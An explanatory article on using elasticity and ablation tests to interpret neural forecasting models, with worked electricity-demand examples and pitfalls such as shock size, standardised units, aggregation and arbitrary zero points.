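# Elasticities and ablation tests as explanations of neural forecasting models, and how far they can be trusted

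## Neural forecasters and the two tests

A neural forecaster is a neural network that estimates future values of a quantity from recent values of that quantity and related ones. Grid operators use such networks to predict electricity demand, and similar models forecast road traffic, weather, prices and deaths in armed conflict. The networks can be accurate, but they contain thousands or millions of fitted numbers, none of which measures the influence of a single input. Elasticities measure that influence from outside the network by changing an input slightly, and ablation tests do so by removing it.

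### What a forecaster takes in and puts out

A neural forecaster's inputs are series of measurements taken at regular intervals, such as every hour or month. Each input series is called a predictor, and the series to be forecast is called the target. The target's own past is usually one of the predictors because, for example, today's demand is a good guide to tomorrow's.

A forecaster does not read the whole history. It reads a window, meaning the most recent L steps, and the window ends at the anchor, the date at which someone makes the forecast. The horizon h is the number of steps from the anchor to the moment that the forecast is for. With x(t) for the values of all predictors at step t, and a hat to mark an estimate:

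ŷ(t + h) = f( x(t − L + 1), …, x(t) )

Here f is the trained network. Most recent designs forecast every horizon up to some maximum in a single pass, according to the survey *How Many Parameters Does Forecasting Need?* (Ait Yahia, El Mahdaouy and Berrada, 2026). Some also accept inputs available in advance, such as public holidays or the next day's weather forecast.

Forecasting electricity load is a typical application. In *Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models for Load Forecasting Under Covariate Uncertainty*, Kaljevic, Arzola and Zhang (2026) compared eight models on three North American datasets, each with five years of hourly load data, along with temperature and other predictors. The networks that they trained themselves took the previous 168 hours (one week) as input and forecast the day ahead. When the eight models were given only past values, their forecasts differed from the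 actual load by about 2.5 to 4.4 per cent on average.

Training sets the numbers inside f, called parameters. The training program slides the window along the past data one step at a time, compares each forecast with the outcome that followed, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the average squared error, (ŷ − y)². Because the error is squared, a miss of 4 GW counts sixteen times as much as a miss of 1 GW.

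A large network can also fit chance patterns in the years it trained on, so its error on those years understates its error on new data. Analysts therefore measure the error on data held out from training. In forecasting, the held-out data come from the end of the record, because a real forecaster cannot learn from the future. Kaljevic and colleagues trained on roughly the first three and a half years, used the next six months to decide when to stop training, and scored the models on the final year.

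### Standardisation

Temperatures run in tens of degrees and loads in thousands of megawatts. To put predictors on a common footing, analysts usually standardise them before the network reads them:

z = (x − mean) / SD

The standard deviation (SD) is the usual measure of how widely values scatter around their mean. If a temperature series has a mean of 15 °C and an SD of 5 °C, a reading of 20 °C becomes z = 1, one SD above the mean.

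The formula doesn't specify which data to use for the mean and SD, and practice varies. They can be computed from the whole series or only from the history up to the anchor. The second option keeps later values out of the input, and the conflict model DynAttn is trained this way. Ait Yahia and colleagues report that, on the standard benchmarks, researchers compute both figures from the training years and keep them fixed.

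Another approach computes the mean and SD afresh for each window, so the network's inputs show how the week departed from its own average. In a warm week with a mean of 19 °C and an SD of 2 °C, the same 20 °C becomes z = 0.5 instead of 1. A last step multiplies the output by the window's SD and adds back its mean to return the forecast to the original scale. Kaljevic and colleagues used this approach to cope with load levels that drift over the years. The two methods can be combined. A sample model description in *Current Benchmarking Hinders Real Progress in Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting* (2025) lists both standardisation of each series and normalisation of each window.

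### A small example: demand and temperature

In an invented region, warm weather raises electricity demand through air conditioning. The target is tomorrow's demand in gigawatts (GW), and the two predictors are today's temperature and yesterday's, both from the same thermometer. As is common practice, the analyst enters the temperature series twice, the second time lagged by one day, and the forecaster treats the two copies as separate predictors with a window of one day.

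Standardise each with a mean of 15 °C and an SD of 5 °C, and call the results z1 (today) and z2 (yesterday). Demand follows the rule

demand = 50 + z1 + z2 + noise

where the noise is random, has mean zero and variance 1, and has nothing to do with the temperatures. Warm days tend to follow warm days, so z1 and z2 have a correlation of 0.95.

If today reached 20 °C and yesterday 17.5 °C, then z1 = 1 and z2 = 0.5, and the best forecast for tomorrow is 51.5 GW. In degrees, the same rule is 44 + 0.2 × today + 0.2 × yesterday, which also gives 51.5 GW.

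A forecaster that has learned the rule perfectly returns 50 + z1 + z2. Its squared error averages 1, all of it from noise that no forecaster could remove. A forecaster that ignored the weather and answered 50 GW every day would have an average squared error of 4.9. This is the noise variance of 1 plus the variance of z1 + z2, which is 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.95 = 3.9. Using the two temperatures together therefore reduces the average squared error from 4.9 to 1.

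### Why anyone needs a test

We can see how this forecaster uses today's temperature without a test. The coefficient of z1 is 1, so raising today's temperature by one standard deviation adds 1 GW to the forecast, whatever yesterday's conditions were.

A neural network has no single coefficient for each predictor. It forms weighted sums of its inputs, passes each sum through a nonlinear function, and feeds the results into further sums. The influence of one predictor spreads over many weights and can depend on the values of all the others. The country-level version of DynAttn, a compact design, has 888,180 parameters for 123 predictors, and some pre-trained forecasters have hundreds of millions. Ait Yahia and colleagues cover competitive models with fewer than a thousand parameters, some of them essentially linear. But even a plain linear map from 720 past steps to 720 future ones has 519,120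 parameters, which makes it hard to interpret in practice even though it is readable in principle.

*NeuralSens* (Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz, 2022) traces attempts to explain neural networks back to the 1990s. Garson's method of 1991 multiplies and adds the weights along the paths from an input to the output. Other methods disturbed the inputs, or rebuilt the network with one input fewer each time. Elasticities and ablations descend from these last two approaches. They suit forecasting because they require only running the model, or at most retraining it, and because users can understand their results. *PAX-TS* (Kreuzer, Zdravkovic and Papapetrou, 2025) gives examples of questions that users of forecasts ask and that a list of weights can't answer, such as why the forecast for 15:00 is so low, or how to raise its trend.

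### The two tests, and why they can disagree

In an elasticity test, researchers raise one input to a trained forecaster by a small percentage, keep the other inputs fixed, and run the forecaster again. The elasticity is the percentage change in the forecast per one per cent change in that input.

An ablation test removes one predictor's information, either by overwriting its values or by training a new model without it, and compares the forecast error on the held-out period with that of the original model. The increase in error shows how much the original model's accuracy depended on the predictor.

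Ablation can also remove several predictors at once. *t0* (2026), which introduces a forecasting model of that name, compares the same trained model with and without covariates (all predictors other than the target's own past). On 30 benchmark tasks with covariates available in advance, including them raised the model's skill score (higher is better) from 36.7 to 43.0. Scores improved on 19 of the 30 tasks. On 12 tasks with only past covariate values, the skill score rose from 32.9 to 35.6.

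An analyst can compute an elasticity today for a future date, because it only compares one forecast with another. An ablation test compares forecasts with what happened, so it can be run only after the outcomes are known. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), which sorts explanation methods into a common scheme, makes the same distinction between methods that explain a model's prediction and methods that explain its loss (its error), and puts feature ablation in the second group.

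A forecaster can therefore react strongly to a useless predictor. The demand example could include a third predictor, z3, that is a standardised series of random numbers. If training on too few days produces the forecaster 50 + z1 + z2 + 0.5 × z3, a rise of one standard deviation in z3 moves the forecast by half a gigawatt, half as much as the same rise in today's temperature. But including z3 raises the average squared error from 1 to 1.25. An ablation that holds z3 at its mean of zero brings the error back to 1, so the loss of accuracy is negative.

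In *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) generated 20 predictors and a target, all independent of one another, so that the best possible prediction was the target's mean. They fitted a standard machine-learning model (built from decision trees, not a neural network) to a small sample, and the model fitted patterns in the noise. SHAP, a score of how far each predictor pushes the predictions up or down, showed that the model relied on these meaningless predictors. When the researchers shuffled each predictor on unseen data and measured the change in error, all 20 appeared irrelevant.

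Both results were correct, since the model did use those inputs and they were worthless. SHAP is not an elasticity, but both are calculated from the model's predictions without reference to the actual outcomes. Kreuzer and colleagues similarly note that an earlier forecaster's importance scores measure how much a prediction changes, whether or not the change is an improvement.

### Three questions that readers run together

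A table headed "importance" can be read in at least three ways. It may describe how the model's output changes when a predictor changes, how much information the predictor holds about the future, or what would happen to the target if someone changed the predictor in the real world. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) separate these readings in *Null importance* by asking what it would mean in each case for a predictor to be irrelevant.

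A predictor is irrelevant to the model's behaviour if changing it never changes the output, whatever values the other inputs take. This definition depends only on the function f, not on any data. An elasticity measures this kind of relevance, but only near the inputs that the analyst tries. In the demand example, the elasticity for today's temperature is 1 GW per standard deviation. In the version with random numbers, the elasticity for z3 is 0.5 GW, even though z3 is worthless for forecasting.

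A predictor is irrelevant as a source of information about the future if the best model without it has the same expected error as the best model with it. This is a property of the data, and Raskutti and colleagues show how much it can differ from the behaviour of a given model. Suppose two predictors are exact copies of each other, the target equals both, and the model returns their average. The model responds to each copy, yet either could be removed without raising the best model's expected error, because the other holds the same information.

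"Best" here also means best within some family of models. Suppose the target is the square of one predictor, and a second predictor equals that square. The second adds no information to the first, but a linear model still needs it because it cannot compute the square itself, whereas a flexible network could. Retraining without a predictor is an attempt to estimate this kind of relevance. Overwriting a predictor's values in a finished model comes closer to measuring what that model relies on, though it measures reliance by lost accuracy.

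Which of the two someone wants depends on the task. An engineer who must approve tomorrow's forecast cares about the model that produced it, but a scientist usually does not. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) gives the example of a biologist searching for the genes behind a biological outcome. Many different models may fit the data equally well, and the biologist has no interest in the particular one that was fitted.

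The remaining question is about intervention. A predictor is causally irrelevant if forcing it to any value leaves the distribution of the target unchanged. A causally relevant predictor may still add no information to a forecast. If X drives M and M drives the target, X adds nothing for a forecaster that already uses M, but changing X would still change the target. *FADO* (2026), which proposes a causal measure of importance, includes such a case, in which the upstream variable has a low standard predictive score but a large causal effect. A predictor can also be informative without being causally relevant, if a hidden third factor drives both it and the target. A good forecaster will respond to such a predictor, although changing it by hand would not change the target.

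In practice, people use forecasters to answer causal questions. They enter the price schedule or dosing plan they are considering, then a different one, and treat the difference between the two forecasts as the effect of the plan. In *Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions*, Bai (2026) tested four recent forecasting models on simulated data where the true effect was known. When a hidden factor influenced both the control and the outcome, the estimated effects from all four models included some of that factor's influence.

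## Computing an elasticity

Computing an elasticity takes two runs of the forecaster and one line of arithmetic. But the result depends on how much the analyst changes the predictor, at which time steps, and how they combine many forecasts into one figure. Published papers differ on all three choices.

### The formulas

Let x be the value of a predictor and f(x) the forecast, with every other input at its real value. The textbook definition is the point elasticity:

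point elasticity = (df/dx) × (x / f)

Here df/dx is the slope of the forecast, meaning its change per unit of x for a very small step. Multiplying by x/f turns the slope into a ratio of percentages. An elasticity of 0.5 means that the forecast rises by half a per cent when the predictor rises by 1 per cent. A negative elasticity means that the forecast falls when the predictor rises.

The finite-shock version needs no slope, only a second run of the model with the predictor raised by a share delta:

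elasticity = [f((1 + delta) × x) − f(x)] / [delta × f(x)]

With delta = 0.1, the predictor rises by 10 per cent. Dividing the change in the forecast by f(x) gives the relative change, and dividing that by delta gives the percentage change in the forecast per 1 per cent rise in the predictor.

Some papers don't divide by the size of the shock. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025), which introduces the conflict model of that name, applies a 10 per cent shock, averages the relative change in the forecast and calls the average an elasticity. If a forecast rises by 2 per cent, this method gives 0.02, whereas the formula above gives 0.2. The ranking of predictors stays the same as long as they all receive the same shock, but a reader who treats the figure as a true elasticity will underestimate the response by a factor of ten.

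Other conventions are easy to convert to elasticities. *From Forecasting to World Modeling* (Hong, Hwang and Shankar, 2026) changed prices by 10 per cent and recorded the ratio of predicted sales after the change to predicted sales before it. A ratio of 0.8 after a 10 per cent price rise corresponds to an elasticity of −2. *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions* (Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2022) recommends the difference f(x + h) − f(x), called the forward marginal effect. It is in the units of the forecast and can be interpreted only if the step h is known.

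Binary predictors need a different formula. A holiday flag is 0 or 1, so a 10 per cent shock leaves a 0 where it was and turns a 1 into 1.1, a value that never occurs. The analyst switches the flag instead and reports the semi-elasticity:

semi-elasticity = [f(1) − f(0)] / f(0)

If the forecast is 60 GW for an ordinary day and 54 GW for the same day marked as a holiday, the semi-elasticity is −10 per cent. Measured from the holiday forecast, the same 6 GW difference is a rise of 11 per cent, so the starting category should be reported with the result.

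To estimate the effect of setting a flag to a given value, Scholbeck and colleagues advise switching it only on dates when it has the other value, because one of the two runs then uses real inputs. Löwe, Scholbeck and colleagues (2023), in *fmeffects*, did this with a random forest (an average of many decision trees) that predicts daily bike rentals in Washington, D.C. Marking the 710 ordinary days as holidays lowered the prediction by 133 bikes on average, and marking the 21 holidays as ordinary days raised it by 196. For any single day, the two switches change the prediction by the same amount in opposite directions, so the averages differ in size only because they cover different days.

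### Running the test

The analyst first picks the anchors, usually from the held-out period. They should cover the conditions in which people will use the forecaster, because the response can vary with those conditions. One test in *HydroTuring*, a set of physical checks for river-flow models by Li, Li and colleagues (2026), applies the same 60 mm storm to a wet catchment and a dry one. A sound model must predict that more of the rain reaches the river in the wet catchment. An elasticity computed only from dry-season anchors would therefore understate the response to rain in the wet season.

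The analyst then chooses which time steps in the window to shock. A shock to the last step alone represents a one-off event, such as a single hot day. Shocking one earlier step at a time shows how the response depends on delay. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* shocks the whole window, which represents a lasting change of level. Some newer forecasters, including the four that Bai tested, also accept planned future values of the covariates, so the analyst can leave the past unchanged and shock only future steps.

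Single-step elasticities need not add up to the whole-window elasticity. Suppose a forecast is 100 when the average temperature of two days is below 20 °C, and rises by 5 for each degree above that. If both days are at 19 °C, raising either one by 10 per cent brings the average to 19.95 °C and leaves the forecast at 100. Raising both brings the average to 20.9 °C and the forecast to 104.5. Each single-day elasticity is therefore 0, but the joint elasticity is 0.45.

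Whole-window shocks also fail on forecasters that standardise each window by its own mean and SD. Raising every value by 10 per cent raises the mean and SD by 10 per cent too, so the network receives the same inputs as before. A covariate standardised this way gets an elasticity of zero, however strongly the forecast depends on its movements within the window.

When an analyst shocks one input series, any inputs computed from that series have to change too. The river-flow networks in *Using LSTMs for climate change assessment studies on droughts and floods* (2019) take five weather series and 27 fixed numbers for each river basin, nine of which are climate indexes. An analyst who raises the rainfall series by 10 per cent should also recompute any index derived from rainfall, because the old value would describe a drier climate than the new series does.

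The two runs must be identical except for the changed input. If the model draws random numbers while forecasting, both runs must use the same draws, and a trial run with delta = 0 should leave the forecast exactly unchanged. Li and colleagues built 18 of their 37 tests on comparisons between runs of the same case, because a model that ignores an input can pass every test based on a single run. Accuracy scores can also miss a faulty response to an input. *Attenuated in-context identification in time-series foundation models* (2026) found that Chronos-2, a widely used pre-trained forecaster, responds too weakly to changed inputs in engineering systems, and that only paired runs exposed the weakness.

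In the demand example, the forecast in GW is 44 + 0.2 × today + 0.2 × yesterday, with temperatures in °C. When both days are at the mean temperature of 15 °C, the forecast is 50 GW. Raising today's temperature by 10 per cent, or 1.5 °C, adds 0.3 GW, which is 0.6 per cent of the forecast. Dividing by 10 per cent gives an elasticity of 0.06. Raising both days' temperatures by 10 per cent adds 0.6 GW and gives an elasticity of 0.12, the sum of the two single-day elasticities, because this forecaster is linear.

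Even a linear forecaster's elasticity varies with temperature. With both days at 25 °C, the forecast is 54 GW and the elasticity for today's temperature is 0.2 × 25 / 54, or 0.09. With both at 5 °C, it is 0.02. The slope is 0.2 GW per degree in both cases, but a 10 per cent increase is 2.5 °C at 25 °C and only 0.5 °C at 5 °C.

### Gradient or finite shock

The point elasticity uses the slope df/dx, which neural network software can compute exactly. It matches the elasticity from a finite shock for the linear forecaster, but the two can differ completely for a nonlinear one.

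Suppose temperature matters only once people switch on their air conditioning:

f = 100 + 5 × max(0, T − 20)

On a day of 19 °C the forecast is 100. The slope at that point is zero, and so is the point elasticity. Finite shocks give the following results:

| Shock | Temperature (°C) | Forecast | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10% | 17.1 | 100 | 0 |
| +5% | 19.95 | 100 | 0 |
| +10% | 20.9 | 104.5 | 0.45 |
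| +20% | 22.8 | 114 | 0.70 |

Every row correctly describes the same forecaster. The gradient measures the effect of a minute change, while an operator worried about a day that turns out 2 °C warmer needs the +10 per cent row. Delta should therefore match a change that someone cares about, and the report should give results for both signs. Averaging the elasticities for the upward and downward shocks, as the standard central-difference formula does, would give 0.225 here and hide the threshold.

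Smooth curves produce a milder version of the same effect. If the forecast is proportional to the square of the predictor, the point elasticity is 2 everywhere, but a shock of +10 per cent gives an estimate of 2.1 and a shock of −10 per cent gives 1.9. A gap of that size is consistent with ordinary curvature, but a much larger one suggests a threshold.

Scholbeck and colleagues argue for replacing derivatives with the change in the prediction over a finite step. People read a slope as the effect of a one-unit step, and in one of their illustrations the resulting error is almost as large as the actual change in the prediction. Derivatives are even less informative for models built from decision trees, because the output is flat between jumps and the slope is zero at nearly every point. A finite step can cross a jump. Neural networks are rarely flat in this way, but the advice to measure the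 step of interest directly applies to them too.

A finite step has its own weakness, because it gives the forecast only at the two endpoints and not along the path between them. Scholbeck and colleagues add a non-linearity measure, similar to the R² of a regression, that compares the forecast along the path with a straight line between the endpoints. A value of 1 means the path is straight, and a value of 0 or less means the line describes the path no better than a constant would. The measure is about 0.09 for the +10 per cent shock above, so it would be wrong to assume that half the shock produces half the effect.

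A large delta can push inputs outside the range of the training data. Scholbeck and colleagues trained a random forest on values of x between −5 and 5, with a target equal to x² plus noise, and then computed the effect of raising x by 1. For every point above 4, the step ended outside the training range, where the effects became erratic. They recommend shrinking such steps or leaving those points out. In the bike-rental example, Löwe and colleagues raised the temperature by 5 °C and excluded 48 of the 731 days because the shocked inputs fell outside the ranges in the data. This check is applied to each predictor separately, so it does not detect unusual combinations of individually ordinary values.

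Delta can also be too small. Neural forecasting models usually compute with 32-bit numbers, which carry about seven significant digits. In the demand example, a shock of one part in a million moves the forecast by 0.000003 GW, less than the gap between neighbouring 32-bit numbers near 50, so the computed elasticity is mostly rounding error. Shocks of 1 to 10 per cent are far above this limit.

A small shock to ordinary days can miss faults that matter on extreme ones. To check their tests, Li and colleagues built a river model that is exact in ordinary storms but caps daily runoff at 25 mm. When they multiplied the largest storm by up to ten, between 1 and 22 per cent of the added rain reached the river, compared with 56 to 100 per cent in a correct model. The test still caught the fault in only six of ten randomly generated weather records, which is a reason to use many anchors as well as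 large shocks.

### Combining many forecasts into one number

A test on several hundred anchors produces several hundred elasticities, but most papers report a single number. The simplest summary is the mean, which is badly distorted when some forecasts are close to zero.

Suppose a shock moves one forecast from 0.1 to 0.3 and another from 100 to 101. The forecasts rise by 200 per cent and 1 per cent, a mean of 100.5 per cent, but their sum rises by only 1.2 per cent, from 100.1 to 101.3. The mean gives both forecasts equal weight, whereas the change in the sum weights each percentage by the size of its forecast, so the second forecast dominates. If the forecasts are deaths in two countries, the change in the sum measures how the overall toll responds. The mean percentage describes the typical country, but here almost all of it comes from a change of 0.2 deaths.

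Hong and colleagues compared predicted and true responses to a price change for each product in each store and week. They weighted the errors by sales so that products that hardly sell would not dominate the score.

Another common remedy is to add a small constant to the denominator, so that the relative change becomes (new − old) / (|old| + ε). *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* does so for numerical stability. The constant prevents division by zero, but where forecasts are small it also determines the result:

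| ε | First forecast | Second forecast | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200% | 1.0% | 100.5% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 1.0% | 50.5% |
| 1 | 18% | 1.0% | 9.6% |

The forecasts are the same in every row. A paper that uses such a constant should therefore state its value. Reporting the change in the total, or the changes in original units, would be better because neither needs a constant.

The denominator uses the absolute value of the old forecast because electricity prices can be negative. If a forecast rises from −10 to −9, dividing the change by −10 would make the rise look like a fall.

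Taking absolute values of the elasticities themselves is riskier. If half the anchors have an elasticity of 0.5 and half have −0.5, the signed mean is zero, as if the predictor had no influence. The mean of absolute values is 0.5, which reflects the size of the influence but not its change in direction. Absolute values also turn noise into apparent influence, because small positive and negative errors can no longer cancel.

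A signed mean can hide effects that differ widely in size and direction. In the bike rental example, Löwe and colleagues found that raising the temperature by 5 °C increased predicted rentals by an average of 307 a day. They then used a small decision tree to split the days into two groups, each with similar effects within it. The temperature rise added 728 predicted rentals on days of up to about 16 °C and removed 196 on warmer days. For a single day at 8 °C, the prediction rose by 2,699.

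It is useful to report the share of anchors with each sign alongside the mean, because a negative average can hide cases where a model predicts unchanged or higher sales after a price rise. Hong and colleagues raised prices by 10 per cent in real supermarket records for snack crackers and counted how often the models predicted lower sales. Chronos-2 did so in 83 per cent of cases and TabPFN, another pre-trained model, in 84 per cent.

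Rare events need their own average, because an average over all events can make an input seem unimportant even when it matters a lot for the rare ones. *Hapi* (2026), which presents a flood-forecasting model, adds random noise to the rainfall input and measures accuracy. This test does not compute an elasticity, but it has the same aggregation problem. With the strongest noise, the overall score for forecasts two days ahead fell only from 0.990 to 0.987 (1 is perfect), while the score for floods of a size expected once in 100 years fell from 0.269 to 0.039.

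### Derivatives of neural networks

Researchers measured the sensitivity of neural networks long before they applied the word elasticity to forecasters. Pizarroso and colleagues trace the partial-derivative method to Dimopoulos, Bourret and Lek in 1995, with later contributions by Muñoz and Czernichow (1998) and White and Racine (2001). A partial derivative is the slope df/dx with all other inputs held constant. The chain rule gives this slope exactly by multiplying the network's weights and the slopes of its nonlinear functions layer by layer.

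The *NeuralSens* software computes the slope at every row of a dataset and reports the mean, standard deviation and root mean square of the slopes for each predictor. A mean away from zero with a standard deviation near zero indicates a straight-line relationship. A large standard deviation indicates a curve or an interaction with other inputs. If both are near zero, the network barely uses the predictor. Pizarroso and colleagues advise normalising the inputs first, because a slope per metre is a thousand times a slope per millimetre. An elasticity doesn't depend on the unit of measurement because it compares percentage changes.

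The 2019 river study applied the method to time series, using networks that predicted daily streamflow in 531 American basins. For each day, the researchers computed the slope of the predicted flow with respect to each fixed basin attribute. They then averaged the absolute slopes separately over the driest 5 per cent and the wettest 5 per cent of days. The averages rank the attributes separately for droughts and floods, but taking absolute values discards the direction of each effect.

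Averaging can also bury a predictor that matters only in a small region. Pizarroso, Alfaya and colleagues (2025), in *Metric tools for sensitivity analysis with applications to neural networks*, replace the single average with a family of them:

(mean of |slope|^α)^(1/α)

The measure is the mean absolute slope at α = 1 and the root mean square slope at α = 2. As α grows, the steepest points count for more, and at infinity the measure equals the maximum absolute slope. A plot of the measure against α is flat for a predictor with a constant slope and rises for one whose influence is concentrated in a few places.

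Their test case had nine predictors, each with 50,000 random values of mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The target was X1² + 2 × X2 + 0.1 × ∛X3. X3 appeared nearly irrelevant under the root mean square, SHAP and shuffling. In the new plot, the curve for X3 rose steeply when α exceeded 4, because the cube root is very steep near zero.

A finite shock that raises X3 from zero to 0.1 adds 0.05 to the target, while the same shock to X2 adds 0.2. X3 has the larger effect only for steps smaller than about 0.01. The curves correctly locate the steep spot, but it is so narrow that it has little practical effect, and a gradient cannot show its width. The plot is therefore most useful for choosing where to run finite shocks.

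### Shocking a peak, a trend or a single point

Multiplying a predictor by 1.1 changes its level. The PAX-TS method of Kreuzer and colleagues can also change other features of a series, such as its trend or its highest point. It has a separate shock for each, all controlled by a scale parameter α (unrelated to the exponent above):

- For the mean, it adds α times the window's mean to every value.
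- For the variance, it multiplies each value's distance from the mean by √(1 + α), which multiplies the variance by 1 + α.
- For the trend, it smooths out the seasonal pattern, fits a straight line and tilts the series so that the slope rises by the share α.
- For a single point, including the highest or lowest, it raises the point by the share α and its neighbours by less. In the published settings, a shock of 10 per cent to one step raises equally high neighbours by 7.8 per cent one step away and 3.7 per cent two steps away. This avoids an isolated spike unlike anything in real data.

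After each shock, the method reruns the forecaster and measures a property of the new forecast, such as its maximum. It divides the change in that property by the distance between the original and shocked windows. The result, called a change ratio, is a slope and not an elasticity, since neither the change nor the distance is a percentage.

Kreuzer and colleagues used shocks of ±1, ±5 and ±10 per cent and averaged the six ratios, reversing the sign for the downward shocks. They justify this with early experiments in which the ratio hardly depended on the shock's size and only changed sign with its direction. The air-conditioning forecaster would not fit this pattern. At 19 °C the ratio is 2.4 for the +10 per cent shock and 0 for the −10 per cent shock, so their average, 1.2, does not describe the response in either direction.

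The experiments covered ten datasets and seven forecasters, including a naive baseline. The input window and the maximum horizon were both 20 steps. The researchers computed a change ratio for every pair of input step and forecast step and plotted the ratios as a grid. On monthly rainfall, MultiPatchFormer's grid showed diagonal stripes, meaning that each forecast month depended on the same month a year earlier. SegRNN relied almost entirely on the last month of the window and was less accurate, with a mean absolute error of 0.80 against 0.37 for MultiPatchFormer.

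Sorting the 60 grids by eye gave six classes. The researchers then compared the average error of each class with the naive forecast, whose error counts as 1:

| Pattern in the grid | Cases | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks of positive and negative influence | 5 | 0.29 |
| Diagonals across the window | 12 | 0.42 |
| Diagonals over the last season only | 6 | 0.46 |
| Other | 5 | 0.71 |
| Last time step only | 24 | 0.96 |
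| All positive or all negative | 8 | 0.97 |

Kreuzer and colleagues conclude that the patterns indicate performance, but their results suggest a more cautious reading because the classes are spread unevenly over the datasets. Four of the five cases in the best class come from a single dataset of hourly series, on which most models did far better than the naive forecast. Sixteen of the 24 "last time step" cases come from three datasets on which no model beat the naive forecast by much. When the latest value is the best available predictor, a good forecaster should rely on it. The rainfall comparison is stronger evidence because it compares different models on the same data.

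The method takes little compute. With six shocks at each of 20 steps, it needs 120 extra runs per window, whereas ShapTime, an earlier method that tries every subset of the window's segments, would need about a million at the same level of detail. On a dataset with seven series, PAX-TS also showed that one series influenced the forecasts of two others more than their own pasts did. *NVExplain* (Li, Ravikiran and Gautam, 2026) produces a similar grid of past steps against horizons, but builds it from the model's internal representations and uses shocks that preserve the structure of the series to fit a simpler model around each forecast.

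## Choosing the units of the shock

A 10 per cent shock multiplies an input by 1.1, and the analyst has to choose the units in which to apply it. Shocking a temperature in degrees Celsius, in degrees Fahrenheit or as a standardised value gives three different elasticities for the same forecaster. Analysts are most likely to use standardised values by mistake, because most networks read their inputs in that form. A script that shocks the network's input arrays will therefore multiply standardised values unless the analyst converts them back first.

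### What 10 per cent of a standardised value means

Write m for a predictor's mean and s for its SD, so that z = (x − m) / s. Multiplying z by 1 + delta and converting back to the original units gives

new x = m + s × (1 + delta) × z = x + delta × (x − m)

The raw value moves by 10 per cent of its distance from the mean, not by 10 per cent of itself. In the demand example, where the mean is 15 °C, a "+10 per cent" shock turns a day of 10 °C into one of 9.5 °C. A true 10 per cent rise gives 11 °C. The table compares the two shocks to today's temperature, with yesterday's held at 15 °C:

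| Today (°C) | Raw value × 1.1 (°C) | Change in forecast (GW) | Standardised value × 1.1 (°C) | Change in forecast (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.5 | +0.1 | 4 | −0.2 |
| 10 | 11 | +0.2 | 9.5 | −0.1 |
| 15 | 16.5 | +0.3 | 15 | 0 |
| 20 | 22 | +0.4 | 20.5 | +0.1 |
| 25 | 27.5 | +0.5 | 26 | +0.2 |

At the mean the standardised shock does nothing, and below the mean it has the wrong sign.

Averaging over many days does not help. For a linear forecaster with slope b, the change in the forecast is b × delta × (x − m), and x − m averages zero over the sample that set the mean. Over the five days in the table, the mean elasticity is 0.059 with the raw shock and −0.001 with the standardised one. (It misses zero only because each change is divided by a different forecast.)

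On held-out data the average can differ from zero, mostly because of drift. The standardised shock raises the forecast by 0.02 GW on average if the held-out year is 1 °C warmer than the training years, and lowers it by 0.02 GW if the year is 1 °C cooler. The raw shock raises it by 0.32 GW in the warmer year and 0.28 GW in the cooler one. An analyst using the standardised shock could therefore report that warm weather reduces demand only because the held-out year was cool.

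When the response is curved, the average reflects the curvature. Suppose demand rises on cold days because of heating and on hot days because of air conditioning. The standardised shock makes cold days colder and hot days hotter, so it raises demand on both and the average is positive, even if warming every day would save as much heating as it added cooling.

Some analysts average absolute values, which prevents the cancelling but produces a different measure. For a linear forecaster, the mean absolute change is delta × |b| × the average distance from the mean, which is about 0.8 SD for bell-shaped data. This ranks inputs roughly by their effect per standard deviation, which can be useful, but it is wrong to call the measure an elasticity.

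Applying the standardised shock to a whole window stretches the series around its long-run mean, much like the variance shock in PAX-TS. This is useful for testing the effect of larger swings, but not the effect of a higher level.

The repair is to shock the raw value first and standardise afterwards, with m and s unchanged:

new z = ((1 + delta) × x − m) / s = (1 + delta) × z + delta × m/s

The mistaken version leaves out the last term, which is 0.1 × 15/5 = 0.3 in the example. With that term included, the 10 °C day goes from z = −1 to z = −0.8, which is 11 °C. An analyst who has only the standardised arrays can still apply the formula if the training code saved m and s.

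Both parameters must keep their original values, because recomputing them from the shocked series would cancel the shock. If the pipeline computes them from the history up to each anchor, as DynAttn's does, the shocked run should reuse the values from the unshocked history.

The forecast also has to be in original units before its percentage change is calculated. Suppose the network predicts standardised demand, mean demand is 50 GW, and a shock raises one forecast from 50.1 to 50.4 GW. The forecast rises by 0.6 per cent, but the same calculation on the standardised output gives 300 per cent, because standardised values measure distance from the mean, which rises from 0.1 to 0.4 GW.

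Gradient-based scores have the same weakness. Nixtla's documentation for neuralforecast, an open-source library of forecasting networks, describes a score called Input X Gradient, which multiplies each input value by the slope of the forecast. This is the point elasticity without the division by the forecast. For a standardised input, the score becomes (x − m) × df/dx, which is zero when x equals its mean, m.

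The library has two scaling options. With `local_scaler_type`, it scales the data before training and leaves the scores in scaled units. With `scaler_type`, it scales each window and can convert the scores back to the original units. The documentation describes the relative scores as valid and comparable under either option. They are comparable with one another, but a ranking in standardised units may differ from a ranking by elasticity.

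### Where zero lies

The size of a percentage change in temperature depends on the temperature scale. With both days at 15 °C, the demand forecaster's elasticity of 0.06 for today's temperature holds only in Celsius. In Fahrenheit, the temperature is 59 degrees, the slope is 0.111 GW per degree and the forecast is still 50 GW, so the elasticity is 0.111 × 59 / 50 = 0.13. In kelvins it is 1.15. The forecaster and the weather are the same in all three cases, but a 10 per cent rise is 1.5 °C when calculated in Celsius, 3.3 °C in Fahrenheit and 28.8 °C in kelvins.

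Changing the unit leaves a percentage change the same only if both units have the same zero point, and Celsius and Fahrenheit do not. If a model's forecast rises with temperature, the choice between them can even change the sign of the elasticity. At −5 °C, a 10 per cent increase gives −5.5 °C, a colder day, so the elasticity is negative. The same day is 23 °F, and a 10 per cent increase gives a warmer day, so the elasticity is positive.

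An elasticity therefore needs a predictor whose zero means "none", such as rainfall, population, electricity load, price, distance or a count of deaths. If the zero is arbitrary, as it is for temperatures in Celsius or Fahrenheit, calendar years, latitudes and some index scores, the analyst should instead add a fixed amount, such as 2 °C, and report the change in the forecast.

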